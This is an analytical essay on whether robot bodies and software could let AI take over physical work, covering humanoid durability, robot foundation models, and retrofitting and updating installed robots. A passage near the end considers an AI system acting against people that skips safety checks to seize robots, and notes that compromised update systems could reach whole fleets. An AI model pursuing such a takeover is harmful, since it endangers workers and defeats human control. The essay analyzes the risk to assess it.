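A body may be able to do a task and still break down before it has done much work. The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA finds that the actuators, gears, batteries and sensors available for humanoids only partly meet industry's needs for robustness and service life. It calls flexible hands the biggest bottleneck. Friedrich (2026), in *AI can't outrun a humanoid's hardware*, explains why the problem is worse for humanoids than for industrial arms. An arm fixed in place can have heavy cables, separate cabinets for its electronics and as much cooling as it needs. A humanoid has to fit its cables, electronics and cooling inside 30 or more joints, where each extra motor adds weight and heat. Friedrich's employer makes chips for robot joints and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but factory trials have run into the same problem.

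*The industrial keynotes were the substance* (Forberg, 2026) reports on several companies' descriptions of such trials at a conference in Stuttgart in September 2026. At the air-conditioner maker Arcelik-LG, a humanoid moved rubber parts with 85% success, but it ran for at most 30 minutes before overheating. Renault and its partner Wandercraft found that motors overheated after two to three hours of heavy lifting. When they tried dexterous hands on metal parts, the hands broke within days. Siemens put the running time of most prototypes at two to four hours, compared with factory shifts of eight to twelve.

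Manufacturers' durability figures also cover only weeks or months of continuous work at factory speed. Honda has put a robot hand through more than 450,000 test cycles. If one grasp counts as one cycle, a hand that grasps something every 12 seconds, the pace of the Arcelik-LG trial, would pass that number after about two months. The specifications for NEO on iFixit give 2,000,000 cycles at normal load, or about nine months at the same pace, but only 100,000 cycles at three times that load, or about two weeks.

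Other machines do better. Boston Dynamics told the Stuttgart conference that its latest Atlas humanoid can lift 30 kg continuously and swap its own batteries, and that a technician can replace any of its limbs in under five minutes. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports a company's claim that its robot completed 2,283 tasks at an electronics plant over eight hours without an error. The run involved one narrow, repetitive job, but it suggests that a robot's body can last a full shift of light work.

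Most of these limits reduce V more than H. A robot that stops to cool down supplies less labor but can still do the task. The hands that broke on metal parts are a more serious problem, because a robot that can handle metal parts for only a few days can't really do the job. Wear also matters more without people to do repairs. A company can tolerate a hand that lasts two months if technicians replace it, but an AI system on its own would need spare hands, robots able to fit them and eventually a factory to make more.

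### Working without good hands

The first reply to Brooks is that people often manage without good hands. Binder points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and no sense of touch. People with numb fingertips can still lift a full glass without spilling it. An intelligent controller might likewise be able to do a lot with crude grippers.

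These cases are good evidence that many tasks don't require a human-like hand. But a hook user still has an arm with muscles that sense force, and often a second hand that works normally. The woman with the matches had the same advantage and still took four times as long. If robots were only slower, they could partly make up for it by working longer hours. Tasks where the worker can't see the object are harder, since hook users and people with numb fingers both rely on their eyes.

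Another reply is to mount the tool directly on the robot. A welding robot, for example, doesn't need to hold a torch as a welder does. In *SwapBot* (2026), operators who brushed and cut with interchangeable mounted tools succeeded more often, and with less mental effort, than with a general teleoperation interface, though the study had only four people at each level of experience. Mounted tools suit factories, where a robot repeats one operation, better than repairs, where a technician may use a dozen tools in an hour. Someone also has to make and deliver the tools before the software advance arrives, or the robots' work will be delayed.

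The third reply is to redesign the workplace. Engineers could lay out cables where a machine can reach them, use connectors that align themselves, and replace whole modules instead of repairing them in place. Aircraft maintenance and data centers already work partly this way. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* compares this with the electrification of factories, where replacing steam engines with electric motors brought only minor gains until engineers redesigned the factory floor around the motors.

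Redesigning facilities for robots could eventually remove most of the tasks that need human hands. But it takes years, people would do much of the early work, and old substations and pipes would remain. The option to redesign therefore strongly supports the claim that robots can eventually replace human labor, but only weakly suggests that they could do so suddenly. A new data center built for robots would contribute to an overhang, while an old one would need rebuilding first.

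The evidence suggests that existing robot bodies could do a lot of light handling in places they can easily reach, but much less forceful work and repair by feel. The table roughly summarizes this for the main types of robot. Its last column includes both physical limits and work that nobody has convincingly demonstrated.

| Type of robot | What the body can do | What it can't do, or hasn't shown |
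|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | Weld, grind and place parts precisely; the largest lift up to 2,300 kg | Work beyond its reach; switch between varied jobs without new tools |
| Wheeled transport robot | Carry goods around a warehouse or factory | Grasp or connect things |
| Wheeled robot with arms | Sort, pack and load machines on flat floors | Climb stairs; work by feel in tight spaces |
| Humanoid | Do light housework; walk, run and carry loads; lift heavy parts for limited periods | Use power tools or dig; handle metal parts for long with dexterous hands; reach hidden fasteners reliably |
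| Excavator, crane or truck with added sensors | Dig, lift and haul | Join pipes, tie reinforcing steel or bolt beams |
| Drone or four-legged robot with sensors | Inspect equipment and read instruments | Carry out most repairs |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Clean floors | Almost any other physical job |

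## How far robot software falls short of the bodies

With their current software, robots can do much less than their bodies allow, mainly because a skill that works on one set of objects in one room often fails with other objects or in other rooms.

### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots on many tasks. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. Later models followed the approach of Google's RT-2, from July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how RT-2 worked. The model received a picture from the robot's camera and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. It replied with a string of numbers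 for the gripper's next position, angle and how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture, and the model got the same question again. A simple task could take dozens of these rounds.

Google made RT-2 from a model that could already interpret text and images. To teach it movement, the company built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, which its workers teleoperated through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. The robot could find a photo of Taylor Swift, even though she appeared in none of this robot data, because the original model had learned from the internet what she looks like. Since the model can already recognize most objects, demonstrations have to teach only movement.

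Developers now combine several kinds of training. In imitation, the model learns to copy what a human operator did in similar situations. Simulation lets many virtual robots practice at once. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Physical Intelligence uses reinforcement learning to improve on what imitation alone can achieve, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

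After this broad "pretraining", developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on data from one task. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) find that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model. They cite a large comparison by the Toyota Research Institute in which, on nearly every task, a fine-tuned model did at least as well as a model trained only on that task. They also note that simulation prepares robots better for moving around than for handling objects, where small errors and contact forces matter more.

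### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

Rivière and Denain graded how well the best available robot could do each of 14 tasks in February 2026. They counted only autonomous robots, which excludes most industrial robots.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC case; insert small objects precisely; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
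| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work within a limited area or scope | Transport a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and have proved their value | Pick and place varied items; survey and inspect underwater |

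Only one of the two tasks in production, warehouse picking, involves handling objects. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that picking robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, handles items from books to bags of candy at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. But it barely moves from its spot, and it works in an area that people stay out of.

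The PC task is the closest to the repairs that AI systems depend on, and no robot had attempted all of it. One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each, and the battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. In both cases the robot could easily reach the port. Inside a PC case, a robot would have to route cables through narrow gaps that it can barely see into.

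Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. If it worked three times as many hours as a person, as in the earlier example, V would be between 0.3 and 1 at these speeds.

The main obstacle they identify is transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot can do some tasks well without much transfer. One from the robotics company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help, but napkins are all much alike. Physical Intelligence had some of the best evidence of transfer. Its robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied bedrooms in homes they had not seen before, though often not on the first try. For most of the other household tasks, nobody had really tested transfer.

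A business can do without transfer if it arranges a warehouse around its robots. An overhang requires much more transfer, because robots would have to take over work in places that people set up for themselves, and perhaps work that nobody has demonstrated to a robot. The table therefore gives little information about S for the tasks that keep AI running, since most of those tasks are not listed and a high grade may apply only to a carefully prepared setting.

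### Tests of household work

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for household robots, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), robots went through a self-closing door, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. On average, they succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. The engineers had fine-tuned an existing model, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. An ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining completed none of the tasks after fine-tuning. The first model's broad training on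 robot data evidently helped with many different tasks, which supports the premise that one software advance could serve many robots.

These results are also an unusually direct measure of the gap between software and bodies. People had steered the robots through the tasks to train them, so the bodies must have been able to do the work, but the software failed almost half the time. In two of the gold tasks, the body was the obstacle, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

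These results came so quickly that Holson, who had thought home robots were at least 15 years away, now says at least six. Holson still expects reliability to take a long time. A robot that can turn a sock inside out might fail with a different sock, table or lighting. Each step toward generality seems to need about ten times as much data.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, gives a much lower success rate of 12% for household work. The figure comes from a simulation called BEHAVIOR-1K, although Stanford HAI's highlights describe the tasks as real household tasks. The simulation's 1,000 activities are based on surveys of what people would like robots to do, and most involve moving around a home and completing many steps. In the 2025 competition, the winning team fully completed 12.4% of tasks and met about 26% of the tasks' goals.

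On RLBench, a simulated test of 18 short tasks, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time. At 90% success per step, a robot would finish a 20-step job only about 12% of the time.

### Progress in the second half of 2026

The biggest advance since these tests is how quickly robots can learn new tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, gives test results for the company's one-demonstration model. A person uses two handheld grippers to perform an action lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording goes into the model's short-term memory. The robot then attempts the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, which included opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, and 83% of the time after very brief training on five minutes of data per task.

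Generalist had not trained the model to learn in this way. The ability appeared during more than eight months of pretraining on recordings of physical work, while the model's errors in predicting the next movement steadily fell. The model could also improvise. After training on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush. Given a dustpan instead, it used that to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. In *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026), Ted Xiao, who worked on robot models at Google DeepMind, compares the leap in ability to using GPT-3 for the first time.

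The tasks were short and simple, and Generalist says skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than fine-tuned ones. The company also describes very brief training as reminding the model of something it nearly knows. This suggests that a demonstration mostly helps the model select and combine movements it has already learned, so it may not help with kinds of movement missing from the training data.

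Generalist's previous model, GEN-1, raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99% with training for each task, according to Li. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it could still fall short on complex tasks at a useful speed. Generalist's newer model learns quickly but with modest reliability, and an overhang would need fast learning and high reliability together.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding demonstrations, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). In October the company opened its newest models to other robot developers, who still have to adapt them to their own applications. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which developers upload data for this purpose.

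### General-purpose models in control of robots

Models such as Claude and GPT can also control robots, even though their developers built them mainly for text, images and code. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested twelve of these models and gave them four ways to control robots. The simulated robots were a four-legged Unitree Go2, a Unitree G1 humanoid, a fixed robot arm and simple machines such as a pendulum. The study also used a real Go2.

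| Control method | What the model does | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each force or movement | At best, kept the Go2 balanced and completed 5.5% of the arm tasks |
| Code | Writes a program that controls the robot | Several models balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds; none got the G1 to stand up |
| Training | Designs and runs reinforcement learning for a new controller | Newer models trained better controllers, but none got the G1 to stand up |
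| Pretrained controller | Gives instructions to a controller that already exists, or corrects it | Much better navigation and handling of objects |

Berman and colleagues combined most of the results into a score, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score averages very different tests, so it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview succeeded 39% of the time. Progress was steadiest when models gave high-level instructions. When models controlled robots directly, only some new models did clearly better than earlier ones.

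The arm tests used 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then chose the arm's next movement. Their success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Newer models got further before failing and were more likely to reach and grasp the right object. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the gripper's camera image to get the distance to an object. Its plans had already been roughly right, but it had trouble locating objects.

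Legged robots fall over if corrections come too late. Berman and colleagues calculate that controlling one in real time would take about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models produced 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while a model chose its next command. Even then, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

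A general model can give a direction and speed to a small pretrained controller, which then moves the robot's joints. Such controllers for walking are available for most commercial four-legged robots. Using one, Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on a set of eleven navigation tests, though models still failed when they had to remember a layout or plan a long route.

For the arm, the researchers paired each model with MolmoAct, an existing vision-language-action model. The general model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. Every model did far better this way than when it controlled the arm directly. Yet on the 40 familiar tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the general models interfered with movements that would have worked. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, several general models had a little success, and Mythos Preview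 completed a significant share of the trials. This could be important because robot models are weakest on new tasks, but the result rests on only 36 trials per model.

The models showed the same weakness in spatial judgment when they controlled the real Go2. None of them steered it through a full lap of an office corridor. One model classified a trash can as safely off to the side, then walked the robot into it and dragged the can for a couple of meters. The general models that Leet and colleagues tested on real robot arms had similar trouble with precision.

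Anthropic has also measured how fast a model can get an unfamiliar robot working. In the first phase of *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of Anthropic researchers with no robotics expertise tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone, and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported that Opus 4.7 had completed four of the tasks by itself in under ten minutes. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361.

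Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the start, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The robot's body was good enough, since people had fetched the ball with a handheld controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched it autonomously, so the robot needed only better software for this task. The test did not involve the harder problem of controlling the legs, which the manufacturer's software handled.

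### Why the missing software could arrive suddenly

Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills between the two phases of Project Fetch, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the gains to general scaling. If this continues, a model developed for office work or programming could prove much better at using robots, without any earlier sign in the robotics industry. Anthropic had warned after the first phase that progress in robotics might be abrupt.

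*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (ameliakmichael, Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes how robot software could improve suddenly. A general model might become capable and fast enough to control robots, most likely by directing smaller models that handle the movements. It might also help researchers train better robot models by building simulations accurate enough to replace most real practice, inferring the missing movements and forces from existing videos of people at work, or inventing better training methods. None of these would necessarily require much new data from real robots, so forecasts that extrapolate from today's data collection could greatly underestimate the pace of progress.

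Robot models also use little of the computing power available. Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, the largest models for robotic manipulation typically used about 1% of the training compute of the largest AI models in other fields. Even that figure includes the compute used to train the language and image models that many robot models are built on. Many of the strongest robot systems come from companies that train much larger models, so these companies could have used more compute if it had helped. Epoch AI concludes that scarce data is a key constraint and that robot hardware may be another. If these constraints eased, developers could quickly scale up training on chips they already have.

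This would be a computing overhang on top of the robotics one, but its effect might be modest. By the earlier estimate for language models, a hundredfold increase in compute would roughly halve the error rate. A robot that was 95% reliable per step would become about 97.5% reliable, and its success rate on a 20-step job would rise from 36% to 60%. Robots might gain more if better data arrived at the same time. Developers may also have used up part of this overhang since 2025. Physical Intelligence built its first π0 model on a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, while *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a robot model with 50 billion.

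GEN-1.5 is probably the best existing example of a sudden gain. Its prediction errors fell gradually, but its ability to learn from one demonstration surprised even its developers. Planning or recovery from mistakes could improve in a similar way. But GEN-1.5's new ability works 59% of the time on tasks lasting a few seconds, so the software still needed much improvement after the jump.

### Why it could take years

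General models have so far had little effect on the pace of robotics. ameliakmichael notes that robot developers often use small language and vision models because these are already good enough to recognize objects and understand commands. A better general model makes little difference because the hard part is movement. Coding agents have become very useful elsewhere but have not dramatically sped up robotics, which may mean that collecting more real-world data is unavoidable.

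Stanford HAI calls data the biggest constraint on robot models. Language models could learn from billions of pages that people had already written, but robot data comes from physical robots or detailed simulations, both slow and expensive. Generalist has partly avoided this problem by recording people at work. Its training data had passed 500,000 hours by April 2026, or about 250 years of full-time work. Data is now less scarce, but each company still has to gather it over months or years. Recordings made with two-fingered grippers also leave out tasks that such grippers can't do, including much of the forceful work and repair by feel that AI infrastructure needs.

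Weak transfer makes a jump across many jobs at once less likely. If every new site or type of equipment needs its own demonstrations, S will rise job by job, even with one-shot learning. A capable AI system might eventually produce the demonstrations itself. Generalist has already taught a real robot some tasks with demonstrations recorded entirely in simulation, although its model was pretrained without simulated data. Such demonstrations can replace those recorded by a person with grippers only where the simulation of the job is good enough.

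Reliability may take the longest to achieve. A robot that performs 1,000 operations a day will fail ten times a day at 99% reliability, but once in ten days at 99.99%. Reaching the higher figure means eliminating 99 of every 100 failures, including rare ones that developers may not have seen. Holson points out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but that Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Robot arms also seem to be improving steadily. One of Physical Intelligence's customers reports better speed and reliability with each new model, but still employs people to help its robots remotely when needed.

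Self-driving cars are an imperfect guide to how reliable robots must be, because a single driving failure can kill somebody. A 99% success rate might be enough for work that a robot can safely retry, such as seating a memory module. Use can also grow quickly after the long effort to make a system reliable. Waymo's paid trips in California went from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week by late 2025.

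A sudden advance therefore seems more plausible for short, light tasks than for skilled repair. Pretrained controllers for walking and simple handling already exist, and general models are quickly getting better at using them. If a new general model could reliably choose the right controller, notice failures and adapt to unfamiliar places, many robots could become more useful within months. But the controllers' skills would limit how far S could rise. Someone would first have to find a way to train any skill the controllers lack, such as freeing a stuck connector by feel, even if the robot's body were capable of it.

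## How new software would reach robots already installed

Copying an AI model to a robot is quick. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, which take up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. A robot with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could download them in about 13 minutes. But the download is useful only if the model suits the robot's body and the robot has a controller that accepts the model's commands, the cameras and gripper that the job requires, and access to a computer fast enough to run the model. A responsible owner would also want proof that the robot is safe with the new software, and someone would have to set up the job.

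Installed robots vary in how easily they could receive and use new software. An older welding arm is near one extreme. It stands behind a fence, has no camera and repeats a fixed program. A 2026 humanoid is near the other. It has cameras and an onboard AI computer, and its maker can update it over the air. Most other robots fall between them.

### Fitting the model to another body

If a model tells two different arms to move their grippers slightly forward, one may move faster or press harder than the other. A longer arm may also have to approach an object from a different side. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 methods or groups of methods for sharing skills between robots. Depending on the method, someone still has to connect the model's plans to skills the robot already has, match its commands to the robot's controls, or adjust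 how the robot grips and pushes.

Developers reduce this work by training one model on many bodies. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a model trained on the pool beat the original laboratories' methods in four of five settings where little data was available. Where a robot already had plenty of data, the pooled model did no better than one trained on that robot's data alone.

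Since then, adapting a model has become much faster. In March 2025, Google DeepMind fine-tuned a model trained on two-armed ALOHA robots to control a pair of Franka arms, and *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 63%. In July 2026 the company announced Gemini Robotics On-Device 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape and sensors are very different. The announcement gives no success rates for the new bodies, so it doesn't show how well the model works after adapting.

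The best-documented result comes from the model π0.7, which learned to fold clothes mostly from smaller, lighter robots. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that the model succeeded 80% of the time when folding shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. Ten expert operators, also folding shirts with these arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. People using the smaller robots had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but the model picked the cloth up from directly above, which suited the larger arms better.

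However, the model had already trained on recordings of the UR5e arms doing other tasks. Even with familiar robots, Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60–80% for new pairings of robot and task, compared with over 90% for many tasks in the training data. Transfer to a completely unfamiliar robot is harder. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) calls it "impractically difficult" without any data from the new robot. *Cloak* (2026) points out that leading claims of such transfer involved grippers that looked almost the same as those in training.

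The startup Skild AI is trying to build a single model for all kinds of robots. Its S1 model, from August 2026, watches one video of a person doing an unfamiliar task and then attempts it. *Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026) reports 66% success, compared with 9% for a similar model given instructions in words. Skild has not released the model or a paper. Chief executive Deepak Pathak says the model can run anything from a four-legged robot to a fixed arm, but that the company has not yet had time to scale it up for humanoids (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*).

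Walking skills may transfer to a new robot more easily than skills for handling objects. Skild AI describes a controller that had to balance an improvised two-legged robot with knobs instead of feet. The robot fell at first, but the controller adjusted using the record of its failures and succeeded on the third try.

Most of the adaptation has to happen only once for each type of robot, so its cost per machine is tiny in a large fleet of identical robots. Individual robots may still need calibration if, for example, their cameras sit at different angles. The robots least likely to be adapted are rare or discontinued types that no AI developer has reason to collect data on.

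### Computing power on the robot or nearby

Some robot models can run on a computer outside the robot. π0.7 predicts 50 movements at a time, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 while the model prepares the next batch. Ai and colleagues trained the model to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. That leaves time to send camera images to a server in the same building, and perhaps to a more distant one, if the model runs quickly.

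A humanoid needs much faster control to balance. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes the control layers in Helix 02, a system from the American humanoid maker Figure. One layer controls the whole body 1,000 times a second, and another turns what the robot sees into movements 200 times a second. In the first version of Helix, the layer above these ran only 7 to 9 times a second. Slow layers like this one can run on a server, but the fastest have to run on the robot.

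Industrial robots typically can't be online "for security reasons", says Nikita Rudin, co-founder of the robot software company Flexion Robotics, in Meyers (2026), *Humanoid Robots Are Getting Cheaper*. Factory owners would have to run large models on servers inside the factory or smaller ones on the robots. Smaller models can be less capable. In June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported about 68% success for its on-robot model and 80% for the full one.

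The welding arm has no suitable computer. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) lists an industrial controller, a safety computer and a handheld programming panel for a typical industrial arm, but lists AI chips only for humanoids. This is one of the easier gaps to fill because the arm stays in one place and has mains power, so a computer's extra weight and power use would matter less than on a small battery-powered robot. Skild AI already runs its model on NVIDIA's Jetson, a small computer built for robots, and an owner could put one beside the arm.

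### Closed controllers

A robot arm's controller turns commands into motor movements. It has traditionally run programs written in the manufacturer's own language, and outside software can't simply take over.

This is changing for new arms. In December 2025 the Japanese robot maker FANUC released a free driver, software that lets an outside computer send commands to its robots up to 1,000 times a second. FANUC's *Accelerating Physical AI Implementation through Open Platforms* (2025) says the driver works with both small and very large arms. But FANUC's *System Requirements* limits it to two recent families of controller, with recent software and certain optional features, so arms with older controllers can't use it even if they are mechanically sound.

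Engineers can connect some older robot arms to modern software, but they have to work on each installation and may need extra features from the manufacturer. The open-source project ROS-Industrial has tested a driver on an older FANUC controller family, with arms that include the ARC Mate 100iC welding robot. *ros2_fanuc_interface* (2025) describes another method, in which an outside computer writes the arm's next target position into the controller's memory.

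New humanoids can be harder to load with outside software than old robot arms. Unitree's R1 Air costs $4,900, but Meyers reports that buyers can't install their own software on cheap models like this. Unlocked editions can cost $9,000 or more. Flexion wipes the standard software from unlocked robots and installs its own. This kind of access can be enough to run another company's AI, as *CLIFT* (2026) showed by fine-tuning Google's on-robot model to control a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a separate controller for walking and balance.

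A manufacturer that can send updates to all its robots could install a new AI model on every one, including those whose software is locked against changes by buyers. Anyone who gained control of the manufacturer's update system could do the same.

### Cameras, grippers and the cost of a retrofit

Software can't make up for a missing camera. The robots in the π0.7 experiments each had a camera facing forward and one on each wrist. VerWey describes industrial arms as having position sensors in their joints but little sensing of their surroundings, with cameras only as an option. To do new work, the welding arm would need cameras, a gripper in place of its torch, and wiring for both. Someone would then have to calibrate the cameras so that the model could relate camera images to the arm's movements.

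Manufacturers are building some of this into new products. Universal Robots, the maker of the UR5e, launched its seventh generation of arms in September 2026. *Universal Robots Launches Gen 7 Platform for AI-Ready Industrial Automation* (Begg, 2026) describes a complete redesign, from the controller to the tool mount. By December, vision software from Inbolt ran directly on the new controller, according to *Inbolt 3D vision runs on Universal Robots’ Gen 7 controller* (Wessling, 2026). *Cobot Deployment Cut From Weeks to Hours With Gen 7* (Voss, 2026) reports that the combination reduces setup from weeks to hours. Because Gen 7 is new hardware, it makes future arms easier to upgrade but doesn't help those already in factories.

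Fitting an old arm with new equipment can cost more than the arm is worth. VerWey puts the price of an industrial robot at $20,000 to $150,000. NVIDIA, promoting Skild's software, says a conventional custom system costs $250,000 or more. If both figures are right, at least $100,000 of that cost is for things other than the robot, such as tools, safety equipment and engineering. NVIDIA says Skild's model has worked on systems costing $4,000 to $15,000 and reaches 60–80% task performance within hours of collecting data. These are a supplier's claims about a partner, but they suggest that better software could remove much of the engineering cost. But at such low prices, an owner might buy a new robot instead of retrofitting an old one.

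### Installing the update and proving it safe

Robots can receive new software overnight if their maker has a good update system, but many young robotics companies don't have one. Their engineers connect to each robot separately or drive to the customer's site, and they eventually lose track of which robot runs which version. Such a company could update ten robots in a day but might take months to update thousands.

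EU law will push robot makers toward better update systems. From December 11, 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires new products with digital elements, including networked robots, to be able to receive security updates. Makers must normally support a product for at least five years. These requirements don't apply to robots put on the market before then unless someone substantially modifies them. The law covers only security updates, but the same connection could usually deliver new skills too.

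Proving that the robot is safe will probably take longer than installing the new software. A fixed program always moves the arm along the same path, so an engineer can fence off that path, but a learned model may move the arm anywhere it can reach. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, covers changes to a machine "by physical or digital means". New software can therefore count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine, including a new safety assessment.

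Owners can limit this work by keeping the fence and the conventional emergency stop, so that safety doesn't depend on the model. But many of the most useful jobs are in places where people also work. Parada writes that Google's newest reasoning model can detect a person coming close and stop the robot safely. If a self-learning system like this performs the safety function itself, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess it. Research offers little help so far, as none of the 21 methods that Domae and colleagues reviewed focused mainly on stopping safely or recovering after a failure.

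Reliability tests also take time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 operations, a tester needs about 30,000 operations without a failure. At 1,000 operations a day, one robot would take a month, while ten identical robots would take three days. Large fleets therefore have an advantage in testing as well as in training, although results from one factory are weak evidence about another.

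An AI system acting against people, or an intruder, could skip these checks, ignore the law and accept a high rate of accidents. Either would still need robots with working cameras, a suitable gripper and enough computing power. Legal and safety checks would therefore probably slow commercial upgrades, but only missing hardware and closed networks would reliably slow a hostile takeover of the same robots.

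### Setting up the job

Even after a robot is upgraded, someone must decide what it should do, bring it the parts and tell it what to do if something goes wrong. *FANUC and Palladyne target the cost of adapting factory robots* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes programming and setup as continuing barriers to automation. FANUC and the software company Palladyne AI have partnered to reduce the cost of this work, but they have not published any measured savings.

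Better models could make setup much faster. With S1, the instruction could be a single video. Rudin says that an engineer needs only a few days to simulate a production line and deploy a hundred robots on it. But Rudin sells such software, and the estimate assumes that the robots can go where the work is. The welding arm can work only within its reach, and moving it means unbolting it, transporting it and building a new safety enclosure. Software alone wouldn't let an arm in a car factory do a job in a data center.

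### Amazon's million robots

Amazon's warehouses show that a software update can reach a large fleet of robots but may change little. In July 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and had robots working at more than 300 sites. It also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements to avoid traffic jams. Amazon said DeepFleet would reduce the fleet's travel time by 10%, which Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes as an estimate.

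The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), tests how well four versions of the model predict robot traffic. The version that did best overall had trained on about 5 million robot-hours of warehouse data. When it predicted the next 60 seconds, its error in the share of time that robots lost to congestion was 3.4%. This is good evidence that the model can forecast traffic, which better routing depends on, but the paper doesn't test how much time the model saves, so it doesn't confirm the 10% figure.

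Better routing with DeepFleet changes when and where robots act, but it gives them no new physical skills. In the paper, a robot can move forward, turn, load or unload, or wait, and a central coordinator assigns its trips. In the formula for robot labor, V rises while S and H stay the same. If robots spend half their working time traveling, a 10% cut in travel time lets them make about 5% more trips. If they travel all the time, the gain is 11%. A robot that carries shelves has no arm, so no version of DeepFleet could make it replace a cable.

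Amazon's robot fleet has most of what a fast update requires: one owner, a few types of robot, and central coordination. But it lacks unused physical ability for new software to exploit. It also depends on people. Amazon says the advanced robots at its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, require 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering.

### Which robots could be upgraded, and how soon

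No survey has measured how many installed robots could take a new general model. The evidence supports only a rough division by type.

| Time needed | Robots | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Recent humanoids and wheeled robots with arms, if they have cameras, enough computing power and a working update system | The maker can adapt the model once and send it to every robot of that type |
| Months to years | Recent industrial arms with open controllers but no cameras or suitable grippers; robots on isolated networks | Someone has to visit each site, add equipment and repeat the safety checks |
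| Probably never | Arms with old or unsupported controllers; rare and discontinued types | A new robot is likely to be cheaper than a retrofit |
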